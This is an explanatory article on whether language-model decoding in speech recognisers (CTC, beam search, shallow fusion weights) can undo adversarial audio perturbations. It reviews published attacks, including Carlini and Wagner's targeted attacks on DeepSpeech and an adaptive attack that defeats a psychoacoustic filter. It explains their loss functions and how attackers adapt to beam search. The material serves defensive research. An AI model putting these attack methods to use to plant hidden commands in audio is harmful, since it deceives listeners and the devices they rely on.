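# Language-model decoding as a defence against adversarial errors in speech recognition

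## How a speech recogniser turns sound into words

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Dictation software, voice assistants and live captions rely on it. Many recognisers combine two models. The acoustic model is a neural network that turns sound into probabilities of characters, word pieces or speech sounds. The language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words without access to the audio. For example, it assigns a much higher probability to "the weather in boston" than to "the weather in bostin". Engineers add it because it corrects many of the acoustic model's mistakes.

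An attacker can deliberately cause errors by adding faint, computed noise to a recording, so that a person notices little but the recogniser writes the wrong words. Since a language model already corrects errors caused by traffic noise or mumbling, researchers have proposed that it might correct these too. Whether it does depends a good deal on how the recogniser divides the work between its acoustic model and its language model.

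### From audio frames to characters

A recogniser first cuts the recording into short slices called frames. DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser from Mozilla, uses 50 frames per second, as Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. For each frame, the acoustic model outputs a probability for each of the 28 symbols in its alphabet, which are the letters a to z, the space, and a "blank" that stands for no character. Five seconds of speech therefore produce a table of 250 columns with 28 probabilities in each.

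That table is not yet a text. People speak at different speeds, a vowel may last three frames or ten, and the training transcripts do not mark where in the audio each letter begins. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is a way to train and read such a network without that information. It allows the network to output one symbol or a blank per frame and then applies a rule with two steps: merge every run of identical symbols into one, then delete the blanks. With "–" for the blank, the seven frames

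c c – a a – t

collapse to "cat", and so do "– c a – – t t" and many other sequences. The blank also keeps double letters apart. "h e l – l o" collapses to "hello", but "h e l l o" collapses to "helo", because nothing separates the two l's. Graves, who introduced CTC with colleagues in 2006, recalls in *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks* that the original formulation had no blank. It could not write the same letter twice in a row, and the network had to go on predicting one letter until the next began, even through a pause.

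One sequence of symbols, with one symbol per frame, is a path. The probability of a path is the product of its frame probabilities, and the probability of a text y given the audio x is the sum over all the paths that collapse to it:

P(y|x) = Σ (over paths that collapse to y) Π (over frames t) p_t(symbol at t)

Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, estimates that the sum covers around 10^40 paths for 100 frames and a text of 50 characters without double letters. The computation is still quick because two paths that reach the same point in the text at the same frame can share one running total from there on.

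CTC multiplies the per-frame probabilities, which assumes that, given the audio, the symbol in one frame is independent of the symbols in all the others. Hannun gives the example of a recording of someone saying "triple A", which can be transcribed as either "triple a" or "aaa". If the first letter is "a", the second should be another "a" and hardly ever an "r", but CTC cannot express this. A CTC network therefore learns only weakly which letters and words go together, and adding a separate language model usually improves its transcriptions a good deal.

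### The prior and the fused score

The idea of scoring sound and wording separately is much older than CTC. Jelinek (2009), who led IBM's speech group in the 1970s, describes its origin in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. His group thought of speech as a message through a noisy channel: a speaker chooses a string of words W, and the recogniser receives only an acoustic signal A. The best guess is the string that is most probable given the signal, and Bayes' rule splits that probability into two parts:

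Ŵ = argmax P(W|A) = argmax P(A|W) · P(W)

The rule also divides by P(A), but this can be ignored because P(A) is the same for every candidate. P(A|W) is the probability that these words, if spoken, would produce this sound. P(W) is the probability that someone would say these words, judged before hearing any sound, which is why statisticians call it the prior. The terms "acoustic model" and "language model" for the two estimates come from the same IBM group.

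For P(W) the group settled on trigrams. A trigram model predicts each word from the two words before it, using counts from a body of text:

P(third word | first two) ≈ count(all three in a row) / count(first two in a row)

These are called n-gram models, where n is the number of words in the window. A bigram model has a window of two words, and a 5-gram model one of five. If the probabilities come from plain counts, a valid sequence that never occurs in the training text gets probability zero, and the recogniser is bound to get it wrong. Jelinek's group therefore mixed the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter windows, which is one of a family of methods called smoothing. Even with smoothing, words outside the window have no influence on the estimate.

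Newer recognisers do not fit the Bayesian formula exactly. A conventional system estimates P(sound|words) and needs the prior to complete the calculation, whereas an end-to-end system, as Bell (2025) puts it in his lecture *End-to-end systems 1*, estimates P(words|sound) directly. In principle that is already the answer. In practice text is far more plentiful than transcribed speech, and engineers want to use it. The speech datasets at Baidu, the company that developed the original Deep Speech recogniser, held up to 3 million utterances, while its n-gram model came from 220 million phrases and covered 495,000 words. Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, combined the two by searching for the text y with the highest value of

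log P(y|x) + a · log P_LM(y) + b · (number of words in y)

This is the fused score. In their examples, the acoustic network alone produced "what is the weather like in bostin right now", and adding the language model corrected "bostin" to "boston". It also corrected "prime miniter nerenr modi" to "prime minister narendra modi".

The language-model weight, a, acts as an exponent on the language model's probability because the score adds logarithms. If the language model rates one text a hundred times more likely than another, a weight of 1 multiplies the odds by a hundred, a weight of 0.5 multiplies them by ten, and a weight of 0 leaves them unchanged. Whether that is enough to reverse a particular error depends on how strongly the acoustic model favours the wrong text. In *First-Pass Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition using Bi-Directional Recurrent DNNs*, Hannun, Jurafsky and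 colleagues (2014) found an n-gram prior at full strength "too constraining" and reduced its weight.

Every additional word multiplies the language model's probability by another number below one, so a search with the language model alone tends to favour texts with fewer words. A positive b offsets this bias. This matters in the third *Deep Speech* example, where the network output "arther n tickets for the game", which has six words, but the right answer, "are there any tickets for the game", has seven.

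Adding the weighted language-model score during the search itself is called shallow fusion. Kannan, Wu and colleagues (2017) tested it on Google Voice Search in *An analysis of incorporating an external language model into a sequence-to-sequence model*. A neural language model over word pieces (fragments of words) lowered the error rate by 9.1% relative to the same recogniser without it. *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) still describes shallow fusion as widely adopted and uses the same formula without the word bonus.

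It would be a mistake to read a as the total influence of linguistic expectation on the output. The acoustic network has seen transcripts in training, and some knowledge of likely wording ends up inside it. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) makes this explicit by factoring the end-to-end model with Bayes' rule into an internal acoustic model and an internal language model. The fused score then contains two language-model terms:

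log P_internal acoustic(x|y) + log P_internal LM(y) + a · log P_LM(y)

An engineer can adjust only the last of them, so a recogniser with a = 0 still has some preference for plausible text. This preference is slight in a CTC system and stronger in systems where each output depends on the previous ones.

### Searching for the best transcription

The score determines which text is best, but there are far too many texts to try them all. The method that needs the least computation is greedy decoding, which takes the most likely symbol in every frame and collapses the result, without a search or a language model.

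Greedy decoding picks the most probable path, which may not give the most probable text. Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. The most probable path is two blanks, with probability 0.36, so greedy decoding returns an empty text. But three paths collapse to "a": "a, a" (0.16), "a, blank" (0.24) and "blank, a" (0.24). Their total is 0.64, which makes "a" nearly twice as probable as the empty text.

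Beam search does better by keeping a fixed number (the beam width) of the best partial transcriptions and extending them frame by frame. The variant for CTC, prefix beam search, stores the beginnings of texts after collapsing, so it can add the probabilities of different paths to the same text. The steps below follow the version that Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues published, with one bookkeeping detail as Hannun later explained it.

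1. Start with the empty prefix, at probability 1.
2. At each frame, try every symbol on every prefix in the beam. A blank leaves the prefix as it is. A new letter extends it.
3. Treat a repeated letter with care. If the prefix ends in "l" and the next symbol is also "l", the result is a double letter only where the previous frame was a blank. Otherwise the same "l" is simply lasting longer. For this reason the search stores two probabilities per prefix, one for the paths that end in a blank and one for the rest.
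4. If the new symbol is a space, a word has just ended. Multiply by the language model's probability of that word given the words before it, raised to the power a.
5. Rank the prefixes by the sum of their two probabilities, adjusted for the number of words. Keep the best k, where k is the beam width, and discard the others. This is pruning.
6. After the last frame, output the prefix at the top.

After the first frame of the two-frame clip, the search holds two prefixes, the empty one at 0.6 and "a" at 0.4. In the second frame, "a" receives 0.24 from the empty prefix, 0.24 from itself followed by a blank, and 0.16 from itself followed by another "a", which gives the correct total of 0.64. A bare search with a beam width of one would have discarded "a" after the first frame and finished with the empty text. Pruning makes the search practical, but it can lose the right answer, because a discarded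 prefix returns only if a surviving prefix leads to it again. Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues kept 200 prefixes, and *Deep Speech* typically kept between 1,000 and 8,000.

The fourth step matters most for a defence. A language model over whole words adds nothing to a word's score until the word is complete. While the search is still at "bosti", only the acoustic probabilities and the scores of earlier words determine which prefixes stay in the beam. The penalty for "bostin" is applied at the space after it, and the language model can favour "boston" only if it is still in the beam at that point.

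The language model is optional in Mozilla's DeepSpeech, according to its documentation page *CTC beam search decoder*, and without one the program still runs a beam search on the acoustic scores alone. So when a paper mentions "beam search", the system it describes may not have used a language model. The decoder described in a tutorial for PyTorch, a machine-learning toolkit, can restrict the search to a lexicon, a list of permitted words, which rules out "bostin" altogether. The program pyctcdecode, used in the experiments in *Improving Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English with Transfer Learning* (2022), only penalises a partial word, and does so as soon as no word in its vocabulary begins that way. These methods all favour real words over non-words. A lexicon does not exclude a wrong word that is in the dictionary, and only the surrounding words can lower that word's score.

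### Measuring errors and setting the weights

The usual measure of a transcription is the word error rate (WER). It counts the substituted, deleted and inserted words in the cheapest set of edits that turns the output into the correct text, and divides by the number of words spoken:

WER = 100 · (S + D + I) / N

"What is the weather like in boston right now" has nine words. The version with "bostin" has only one error, a substitution, so its WER is 100 · 1/9, or about 11%. The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation using characters instead of words. The sentence has 44 characters, including spaces, and one is wrong, so the CER is about 2%. The error rate can exceed 100% if a recogniser writes many extra words, because insertions count as errors but do not increase N.

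Hannun, Jurafsky and colleagues measured both rates for one CTC network with three ways of decoding, on readings from the *Wall Street Journal*:

| Decoding | CER (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no language model | 10.0 | 35.8 |
| Prefix beam search with a 20,000-word dictionary | 8.5 | 24.4 |
| Prefix beam search with a bigram model | 5.7 | 14.1 |

The acoustic network is identical in all three rows, so the fall from 35.8% to 14.1% comes entirely from decoding. A good part of that fall comes from correcting spelling, because many of the greedy errors were misspellings of mostly correct words, like "bostin". *Deep Speech 2* (2015), on the successor to the Baidu system, supports this. The language model helped more in English than in Mandarin, and the paper suggests that it would probably help less if the English network wrote whole syllables or words. People understandably hoped for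 a similar effect against attacks, but fixing the spelling of a word that the acoustic model has nearly right is much easier than recovering a word that it has replaced with another.

Engineers choose a and b by decoding a held-out set of recordings with many combinations of values and keeping the combination with the fewest errors. Both of the 2014 papers call this procedure cross-validation. *Language model fusion for streaming end to end speech recognition* (2021) notes that shallow fusion is sensitive to the weight, which usually has to be found with a sweep. The held-out recordings may contain plenty of ordinary noise, but nobody has attacked them, so the resulting value of a reflects how far one can trust the acoustic model on unattacked speech. An attack makes the acoustic scores much less trustworthy but does not change a.

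### Kinds of attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the audio, computed to cause a transcription error. If x is the original recording and δ the perturbation, the recogniser receives x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the transcription is wrong in any way, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the recogniser outputs a sentence the attacker chose. *DOMPTEUR* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a recording of "Play the Beatles" that is transcribed as "Unlock the front door".

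Carlini and Wagner consider untargeted attacks on speech usually uninteresting, because an attacker gains little from turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". That is fair for an attacker who wants to issue commands, but untargeted errors are useful to someone who wants to keep a conversation out of a transcript, if the errors are bad enough to hide the meaning. The type of attack also matters for the defence, because a language model is good at removing misspellings, whereas a target such as "unlock the front door" is fluent English and may well have a high prior probability.

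Attacks also differ in what the attacker can see. With white-box access, the attacker has the model and all its parameters, and so can compute gradients. *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) explains that the standard attack on DeepSpeech requires gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each audio sample makes the desired text more probable, and the attacker repeats such changes until the model outputs that text. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit audio and read the output. One option is then a transferred attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an available model, perhaps an imitation of the hidden one, and uses it against the hidden model.

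An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. White-box access alone does not make an attack adaptive, because an attacker may have every parameter of the acoustic model and still compute the perturbation as if the recogniser used greedy decoding without a language model. An adaptive attacker would include the language model and the beam search in the calculation.

Experiments by Eisenhofer and colleagues show how much an adaptive attacker can change a result. Before the recogniser processes a recording, their defence filters out sounds that people cannot hear. An existing attack that hides its perturbation in those sounds failed completely at the filter's basic setting. The researchers then built the filter into the attack. At the same setting, the new attack succeeded on all 50 test recordings, counting the best of several runs for each, although the perturbations had to be louder.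 It failed on all 50 only at the strictest setting, which raised the error rate on ordinary speech.

When word error rate (WER) is measured against the words the person spoke, a high WER means that the attack did damage. Eisenhofer and colleagues instead measure it against the attacker's target, so a WER of 0% means that the attack succeeded perfectly. An unsuccessful targeted attack can give a WER above 100%, because the recogniser still writes the original sentence and most of its words count as insertions.

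The loudness of a perturbation is usually given as a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log10(energy of the speech / energy of the perturbation)

A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation relative to the speech. At 20 dB the speech has a hundred times the energy of the perturbation, at 0 dB they have equal energy, and below zero the perturbation has more. Eisenhofer and colleagues use a segmental version, which averages the ratios calculated for each 16-millisecond segment. Carlini and Wagner use a different measure with the opposite sign, comparing the loudest point of the perturbation with the loudest point of the speech. On their scale, −30 dB is a quiet perturbation whose peak is about a thirtieth as high as that of the speech, whereas an SNR of −30 dB would mean a perturbation with a thousand times the energy of the speech. Neither measure is enough to determine what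 a listener would notice, because a loud tone can mask softer sounds at nearby frequencies, so Eisenhofer and colleagues also ran a listening test with people.

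## When a language model can overturn a wrong transcription

Suppose someone says "turn the light off" and a perturbation makes the acoustic model score "turn the right off" higher. If both sentences are still in the beam at the end of the recording, the recogniser outputs the one with the higher fused score. The language model therefore corrects the error exactly when it raises the fused score of "turn the light off" above that of "turn the right off".

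### The margin condition

Let y be the true text, w the wrong text and x' the perturbed audio, and let |y| and |w| be the numbers of words. The true text wins if

log P(y|x') + a · log P_LM(y) + b · |y| > log P(w|x') + a · log P_LM(w) + b · |w|

Moving the acoustic terms to the right and everything else to the left gives

a · [log P_LM(y) − log P_LM(w)] + b · (|y| − |w|) > log P(w|x') − log P(y|x')

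The right side is the acoustic margin, which is how much higher the acoustic model scores the wrong text than the true text on this audio. The square brackets contain the language-model margin, which is how much more probable the true text is as English. The term with b matters only when the texts differ in number of words. A positive b favours the text with more words, so a wrong text that has two short words in place of one long word gets a small bonus.

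The scores are natural logarithms, so a margin of 1 means that one text is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, and a margin of 10 means that it is about 22,000 times as probable.

An attacker works mainly on the right side. The standard untargeted attack, described in *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021), searches for the perturbation that maximises the network's loss on the true transcript. For a CTC network this loss is −log P(y|x'), so the attack lowers the score of the true text. A targeted attack minimises the same loss on the attacker's sentence, which raises log P(w|x'). Both widen the acoustic margin. A targeted attacker also chooses w, which sets the language-model margin. For example, *Watch What You Pretrain For* (Olivier, Abdullah and Raj, 2022) took its targets from the transcripts of other recordings, and such sentences may be just as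 plausible as the true ones.

Ordinary noise has a different effect from a successful attack, which can lead the acoustic model to assign high probability to a wrong transcription. *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (2024) compares the candidate transcriptions that Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, produced for one recording with background chatter at 10 dB and at 0 dB. At 0 dB, where the chatter was louder, the scores were lower and the candidates more varied. This is only one recording, but it is consistent with the usual view that noise leaves several texts with similar acoustic scores. A language model's prior can easily reverse such small differences, which would explain why Chiquier and colleagues measured a benefit from a language model under white noise.

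### Three invented examples

The numbers below are invented, with a = 0.5 and b = 0. Each total is the acoustic score plus half the language-model score.

| Candidate | Acoustic score | Language-model score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lighd" (wrong) | −4.0 | −12 | −10.0 |
| "light" (true) | −5.5 | −4 | −7.5 |
| | | | |
| "right" (wrong) | −4.0 | −4.5 | −6.25 |
| "light" (true) | −6.0 | −4 | −8.0 |
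| | | | |
| "stop" (wrong) | −6.0 | −2 | −7.0 |
| "stoop" (true) | −5.5 | −8 | −9.5 |

The acoustic model scores "lighd" 1.5 higher than "light". The language model scores "light" 8 higher than "lighd", because "lighd" is not a word. With a language-model weight of 0.5, that 8 counts as 4, so the recogniser writes "light". It would do so at any weight above about 0.19.

The language model does not overturn the wrong transcription "right" at the current weight of 0.5. Because "right" is a common word, the model scores "light" only 0.5 higher, and the weight reduces this to 0.25. The acoustic margin in favour of "right" is 2.0, so the error remains. Correcting it would require a weight above 4.

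The acoustic model scores the correct word, "stoop", 0.5 higher than "stop". The language model scores the much more common "stop" 6 higher, or 3 after weighting, which causes an error that greedy decoding would not have made. The recogniser keeps "stoop" only if the weight is below about 0.08. Since repairing "lighd" requires a weight above 0.19, no single weight gets both words right.

The condition compares the true text with one wrong text, but the true text has to outscore every wrong text. Suppose the audio that produced "lighd" also gave "like" an acoustic score of −5.0 and a language-model score of −4. The total for "like" would be −7.0, ahead of "light" at −7.5. The language model would then have replaced the non-word with a wrong word that a reader is less likely to notice.

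An attacker can also make "lighd" win again by lowering the acoustic score of "light" further. If that score falls from −5.5 to −10 and nothing else changes, the acoustic margin grows to 6.0, the total for "light" falls to −12.0, and "lighd" wins at −10.0. More generally, if the language model prefers the true text by G, a language-model weight of a can overturn acoustic margins only up to a · G. Smoothing gives every word some probability, so G is finite, and for any fixed weight a large enough acoustic margin can defeat the language model.

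A large acoustic margin can build up from small changes in many frames. Log probabilities add up along a path, so a shift of 0.5 in each of 20 frames changes the path's total by 10. Only experiments can show how large a margin an attacker can achieve with a quiet perturbation. However large it is, a lexicon still excludes a non-word such as "lighd".

### Why isolated errors are easier to repair

The examples give each word a single language-model score, but in a sentence that score depends on the neighbours. Take "turn the light off now" and a trigram model. The word "light" occurs in three of the factors that make up the probability of the sentence:

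P(light | turn the) · P(off | the light) · P(now | light off)

If the recogniser writes "right" instead, these three factors change and all the others cancel. When the error is isolated, the words around it are correct, so all three factors can count as evidence for "light". A larger window adds more such factors.

That evidence is weaker when neighbouring words are damaged too. Suppose, again with invented numbers and a language-model weight of 0.5, that "light off" has a language-model score of −6 in this sentence, while "right off", "light of" and "right of" each have −9. Restoring either word lowers the acoustic score by 1.0. If the attack has damaged only "light", restoring it adds half of 3, or 1.5, to the total score and subtracts 1.0, so the recogniser makes the repair. If the attack has damaged both words, restoring both still adds 1.5 but subtracts 2.0, so the error remains. Restoring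 only one of the two doesn't help, because "turn the light of" has no better a language-model score than "turn the right of".

A language model can sometimes correct adjacent errors. In "prime miniter nerenr modi", an example from Hannun and colleagues, it restored two damaged words side by side. "Prime" and "modi" were intact, and few other words would fit such a fixed phrase. The damage was also mild, since the paper describes such errors as phonetically plausible renderings of English words, and the transcription was probably close to the right spelling. An attack that replaces most of a sentence with other fluent words leaves neither the intact context nor the close spelling, and each wrong word then makes the others more probable under the language model.

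### True text that drops out of the beam

The true text may be discarded before the search ends, because a word-level language model cannot raise the score of "light" until the word is complete. If the beam keeps only three prefixes and the acoustic model scores three misspellings above "light", the search drops the right word one step before the language model could have raised its score enough to keep it. An attack may therefore succeed by pushing the true prefix below the cut-off for a few frames, even if the true text would have had the higher fused score.

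Beam search is more likely to drop the correct transcription when a sentence is damaged in several places, because the alternatives multiply. Two candidates at each of ten points make 1,024 combinations. A beam of 200 prefixes holds fewer than a fifth of them, so it may never include the one with all ten correct.

Kannan and colleagues ran into this problem on ordinary speech when they searched without the language model and used it only to rescore the finished candidates, instead of adding its score during the search. In their first trials on *Wall Street Journal* readings, rescoring removed some errors but fewer than shallow fusion did, because the search sometimes pruned the correct beginning early and the correct transcription never reached the list of candidates. *Improving Rare Word Recognition with LM-aware MWER Training*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), reports similar results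 from experiments at Google. With a beam of eight and the same type of language model, the error rate on one set of rare names was 14.4% with rescoring and 13.8% with shallow fusion. On ordinary voice searches, both methods had an error rate of 5.9%.

Research on contextual biasing, which raises the scores of a supplied list of phrases such as a user's contacts, addresses the same problem. *Phoneme-Based Contextualization for Cross-Lingual Speech Recognition in End-to-End Models* (2019) cites earlier work in which a bonus on each fragment of a word kept the candidate in the beam, whereas a bonus at the end of the word came too late. *Contextual Biasing with the Knuth-Morris-Pratt Matching Algorithm* (2023) describes a method that adds the bonus to many possible extensions before pruning. A second method in the paper needs less computation but adds the bonus only to the extensions that survive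 pruning, so it doesn't help a phrase that has just been pruned.

A wider beam reduces the danger but requires more computation, and the search can fail in other ways. Peyser, Mavandadi and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Tail Performance of a Deliberation E2E ASR Model* that shallow fusion at first made their recogniser worse, raising the error rate on a set of map queries from 19.9% to 21.0%. Much of the increase came from transcripts that stopped after a few words, an extreme case of the bias towards short texts. Adjusting *a* and a term that rewards complete transcripts was not enough. The error rate fell below its starting point, to 18.7%, only after they also widened the beam and tightened the rule for ending a sentence. A missing word in a transcript of attacked audio could therefore result from the search rather than from either model's scores.

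### Names and rare words

"Stoop" lost to "stop" because "stoop" is rare in text, and most names are rarer still. Even large modern recognisers are far less reliable on names, acronyms and technical terms than on common words, according to *How to Recognize New Words* (2026). These words often carry the information, but there are so few of them that a recogniser can miss most and still have a low WER.

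*Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) gives two reasons. Names often break the usual relation between spelling and sound, and the network's internal language model works against them. That internal model is part of what the margin condition treats as acoustic evidence. With the factorisation from *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, the right side becomes

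[log P_internal acoustic(x'|w) − log P_internal acoustic(x'|y)] + [log P_internal LM(w) − log P_internal LM(y)]

If y contains an unusual name and w a common phrase, the second bracket is likely to be positive. The name is then at a disadvantage even before the external language model's score is added, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to change it. Consistent with this, Chiquier and colleagues found that the words hardest to disrupt were very common ones, such as "the" and "they".

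Wang and colleagues found that an external language model can improve the recognition of names. They synthesised speech for queries containing proper nouns that occurred fewer than five times in the recogniser's training data. They trained their language model on a sample of 50 billion text queries, selected to improve its coverage of rare words. Adding it lowered the error rate on map queries from 15.7% to 10.3% and on YouTube queries from 24.3% to 18.3%. On ordinary voice searches it made almost no difference (6.4% and 6.3%). The text contained names that the speech data lacked, so the language-model margin had the right sign for many of them. *Lookup-Table Recurrent Language Models for Long Tail Speech Recognition* (2021) also reports a 23.4% relative gain on rare word sequences from shallow fusion with a language model designed for them.

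A language model's training text seems to matter more than its size. Peyser and colleagues tested search queries whose words have surprising pronunciations. Increasing the language model from four to eight layers left the error rate at 47.1%. Restricting its training text to sentences with at least one rare word lowered the rate to 46.6%, a small gain that still left nearly half the words wrong. A language model may have learned a name and still be unable to correct the transcription, because the acoustic model gives the correct spelling so little probability that it is never a serious candidate.

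The mistakes that remain after a language model is applied can be real English words. With a language model in place, one version of the recogniser that Wang and colleagues tested transcribed the name of the American footballer "Justin Pugh" as "just in Pew", and "where is longyearbyen" as "where is long you're viewing". A lexicon would accept nearly all of these words. It can even do harm. Kannan and colleagues point out that an end-to-end network can "sound out" a name it has never seen, but a fixed list of permitted words prevents it from writing the result.

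### The cost of a higher weight

If a fixed weight is too low to overturn an error, the obvious remedy is to raise it. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* (2020) shows what happens on speech that nobody has attacked. The experimenters trained a recogniser on YouTube videos, tested it on voice searches, and added a language model that had learned from voice-search transcripts. With the bonus for output length held constant, the error rate changed as follows:

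| Language-model weight | WER (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 17.21 |
| 0.20 | 15.80 |
| 0.25 | 15.14 |
| 0.30 | 14.83 |
| 0.35 | 14.92 |
| 0.40 | 15.34 |
| 0.45 | 16.25 |

Without a language model, the best result was 18.04%. Increasing the language model's weight fixes more errors than it causes up to 0.30, and causes more than it fixes beyond that. Even near the best setting, some errors become more common. On a separate test set, shallow fusion reduced substituted words from 9.6% to 5.8% but increased deleted words from 3.9% to 4.6%.

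The best weight also depends on the acoustic model. It was 0.3 for a recogniser trained only on YouTube, 0.2 after further training on ten hours of voice searches, and 0.1 after training on 21,000 hours. The language model lowered the error rate by 3 percentage points for the YouTube-only recogniser, but by only 0.1 after the 21,000 hours. So a recogniser that suits its users' speech will tend to have a low weight, which works for ordinary speech but gives the language model little influence over the transcription during an attack. Even between ordinary test sets, *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021) finds that the best weights "fluctuate dramatically", and that the best weight for one set can produce more errors on another than using no language model.

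Some of the lost accuracy comes from counting the likelihood of a word sequence twice, once inside the network and once in the external language model. The density-ratio method subtracts an estimate of the network's contribution, using the score of a language model trained on the recogniser's training transcripts. In the YouTube experiment, this allowed the external model a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the error rate was 13.0%, compared with 14.5% without the subtraction. Accuracy still declined when the weight was much higher.

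A fixed weight is also a compromise between individual recordings. Sato, Moriya and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Dynamic Adjustment of Language Model Scaling Factor for Automatic Speech Recognition*, decoded about 3,500 Japanese requests to a personal assistant at every whole-number weight from 1 to 30. These weights are large compared with 0.5 because they used a conventional system. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) explains that such systems add up the acoustic scores of many frames as if the frames were independent, although neighbouring frames largely repeat one another, and that engineers raise the language-model weight to compensate.

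The weights that gave a correct transcription were spread over the whole range. Choosing the best weight for each recording would have produced about 34% fewer wrong sentences than the best single weight. That is an upper limit, since the choice requires knowing the right answer, and some recordings came out wrong at every weight. In another recording, the speaker dropped a grammatical particle, as people do in casual Japanese. The recogniser inserted the particle at the fixed weight, because the sentence is more probable with it, but transcribed the speech correctly at a lower weight. Raising the weight as a precaution presumably risks the same error with dialect, slang and unfinished sentences.

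Sato and colleagues then trained a network to predict a suitable weight from the sound alone. On a second set of recordings, sentence errors fell from 27.5% to 24.4%; a perfect choice of weight would have reduced them to 21.7%. *Language model accuracy and uncertainty in noise cancelling* (Becerra Yoma, Brito and Silva, 2003) had already used the underlying idea, letting the language model guide the search where noise had made the acoustic evidence unreliable.

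This seems attractive as a defence because the weight would rise only when needed, but it depends on detecting when the acoustic evidence has become unreliable. Sato and colleagues warn that a noise estimate is not always enough to detect this. A quiet perturbation adds little noise to estimate. None of these experiments included attacked audio, and an adaptive attacker could compute a perturbation that causes errors in both the weight predictor and the recogniser.

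## DeepSpeech, 2018: targeted attacks under greedy decoding and beam search

In 2018 Carlini and Wagner showed that a quiet perturbation can shift the acoustic scores in Mozilla's DeepSpeech far enough for it to output a completely different sentence. Houdini, the best targeted attack before theirs, could only reach phrases that sounded similar to the original. DeepSpeech has since fallen behind newer recognisers, but the experiment is a useful starting point because one of its two attacks depended on the decoder.

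### The attack on the CTC loss

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 test recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice speech dataset and randomly picked ten wrong sentences as targets for each, for a total of 1,000 attacks. Targets were limited to 50 characters per second of audio, the most the network could output. An attack succeeded only if the output matched the target exactly. The attackers had white-box access to the network and fed it the altered files directly, without playing them through a loudspeaker.

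The attack looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

|δ|² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, target)

The first term keeps the perturbation quiet. Lowering the second makes the target more probable, and c sets the balance between the two. The search also keeps the peak of δ under a limit:

1. Begin with a generous limit. Use the gradient to adjust all the audio samples together, up to 5,000 times.
2. When the recogniser writes the target, lower the limit and continue.
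3. Stop when the search finds no solution under the new limit, and keep the last one that worked.

Each attack took about an hour on a single graphics card, and all of them succeeded. The mean distortion was −31 dB, and 95% of the values lay between −15 and −45 dB. These figures use Carlini and Wagner's scale, which compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech. The perturbation had to be about 0.1 dB louder for each extra character in the target.

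### A quieter attack that depends on greedy decoding

Minimising the CTC loss adds more noise to the audio than the attack needs. Carlini and Wagner give the example of a target "ABCD" when the network already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter has to change, but minimising the loss also makes the "A" more like an "A".

Their second loss treats each frame separately and stops as soon as the target symbol is in the lead:

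loss for one frame = max(highest probability of any other symbol − probability of the target symbol, 0)

The formula printed in the paper reverses the two probabilities, which would penalise a lead. The version above follows the paper's explanation in words.

This loss requires a symbol to be assigned to each frame. Carlini and Wagner therefore started from an adversarial example produced by the first attack, took its most probable path, and held that path fixed while they made the perturbation quieter. They also gave each frame its own value of c, because some characters are harder to produce than others and a single value has to be large enough for the hardest. The mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 dB, which more than halves the peak of the perturbation.

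However, these quieter examples were guaranteed to produce the target sentence only under greedy decoding. Under beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target exactly. The paper does not report how many examples failed in this way or how many characters were wrong.

The two-frame clip used earlier to explain greedy decoding shows why this happens. Suppose the attacker's target is the empty text. In both frames, the blank has probability 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. Greedy decoding returns the empty text, but beam search returns "a", whose three paths have a total probability of 0.64. For beam search to return the empty text, the blank would need a probability above about 0.71 in each frame, since 0.71 squared is just over a half. The attack stops at 0.6 because the second loss is already zero there.

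The first loss suits beam search because it measures the total probability of the target text over all its paths, and beam search looks for the text with the highest total. Once the target has more than half of all the probability, no other text can have a higher total. Carlini and Wagner's wording implies that the louder examples from the first attack did work under beam search. Beam search alone is therefore a weak defence, because an attacker who expects it can go back to the first loss and accept a perturbation that is about 7 dB louder on average.

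A slim lead should also be easy for a language model to overturn. If the target symbol has a probability of 0.51 in a frame and its rival has 0.49, the acoustic margin is only 0.04, and even a low language-model weight could reverse it. The speaker's own words would not necessarily come back, because the texts that beam search found were already close to the attacker's sentence, and a language model that corrects the spelling of a nearly complete target would help the attacker.

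### Whether the n-gram model was running

The failure under beam search is evidence about language models only if the beam search included one. Carlini and Wagner define decoding as a search for the text with the highest P(text | audio), using only the acoustic network's probabilities. Their definition of beam search includes no language-model score, and they do not say whether they loaded DeepSpeech's n-gram model.

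The available code suggests that the search used no language model. Carlini and Wagner's public attack program takes a recording, a target sentence and the saved acoustic network, and has no option for a language-model file. This is not conclusive, because according to the program's instructions it is not the code used in the paper, and reproducing the results requires an older version. Other researchers published code with *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples using Temporal Dependency*, a 2019 conference paper. According to a comment in that code, it uses the same decoding as Carlini, and the next lines call the standard beam search in TensorFlow, a machine-learning toolkit, with a beam width of 1,000 and no language model.

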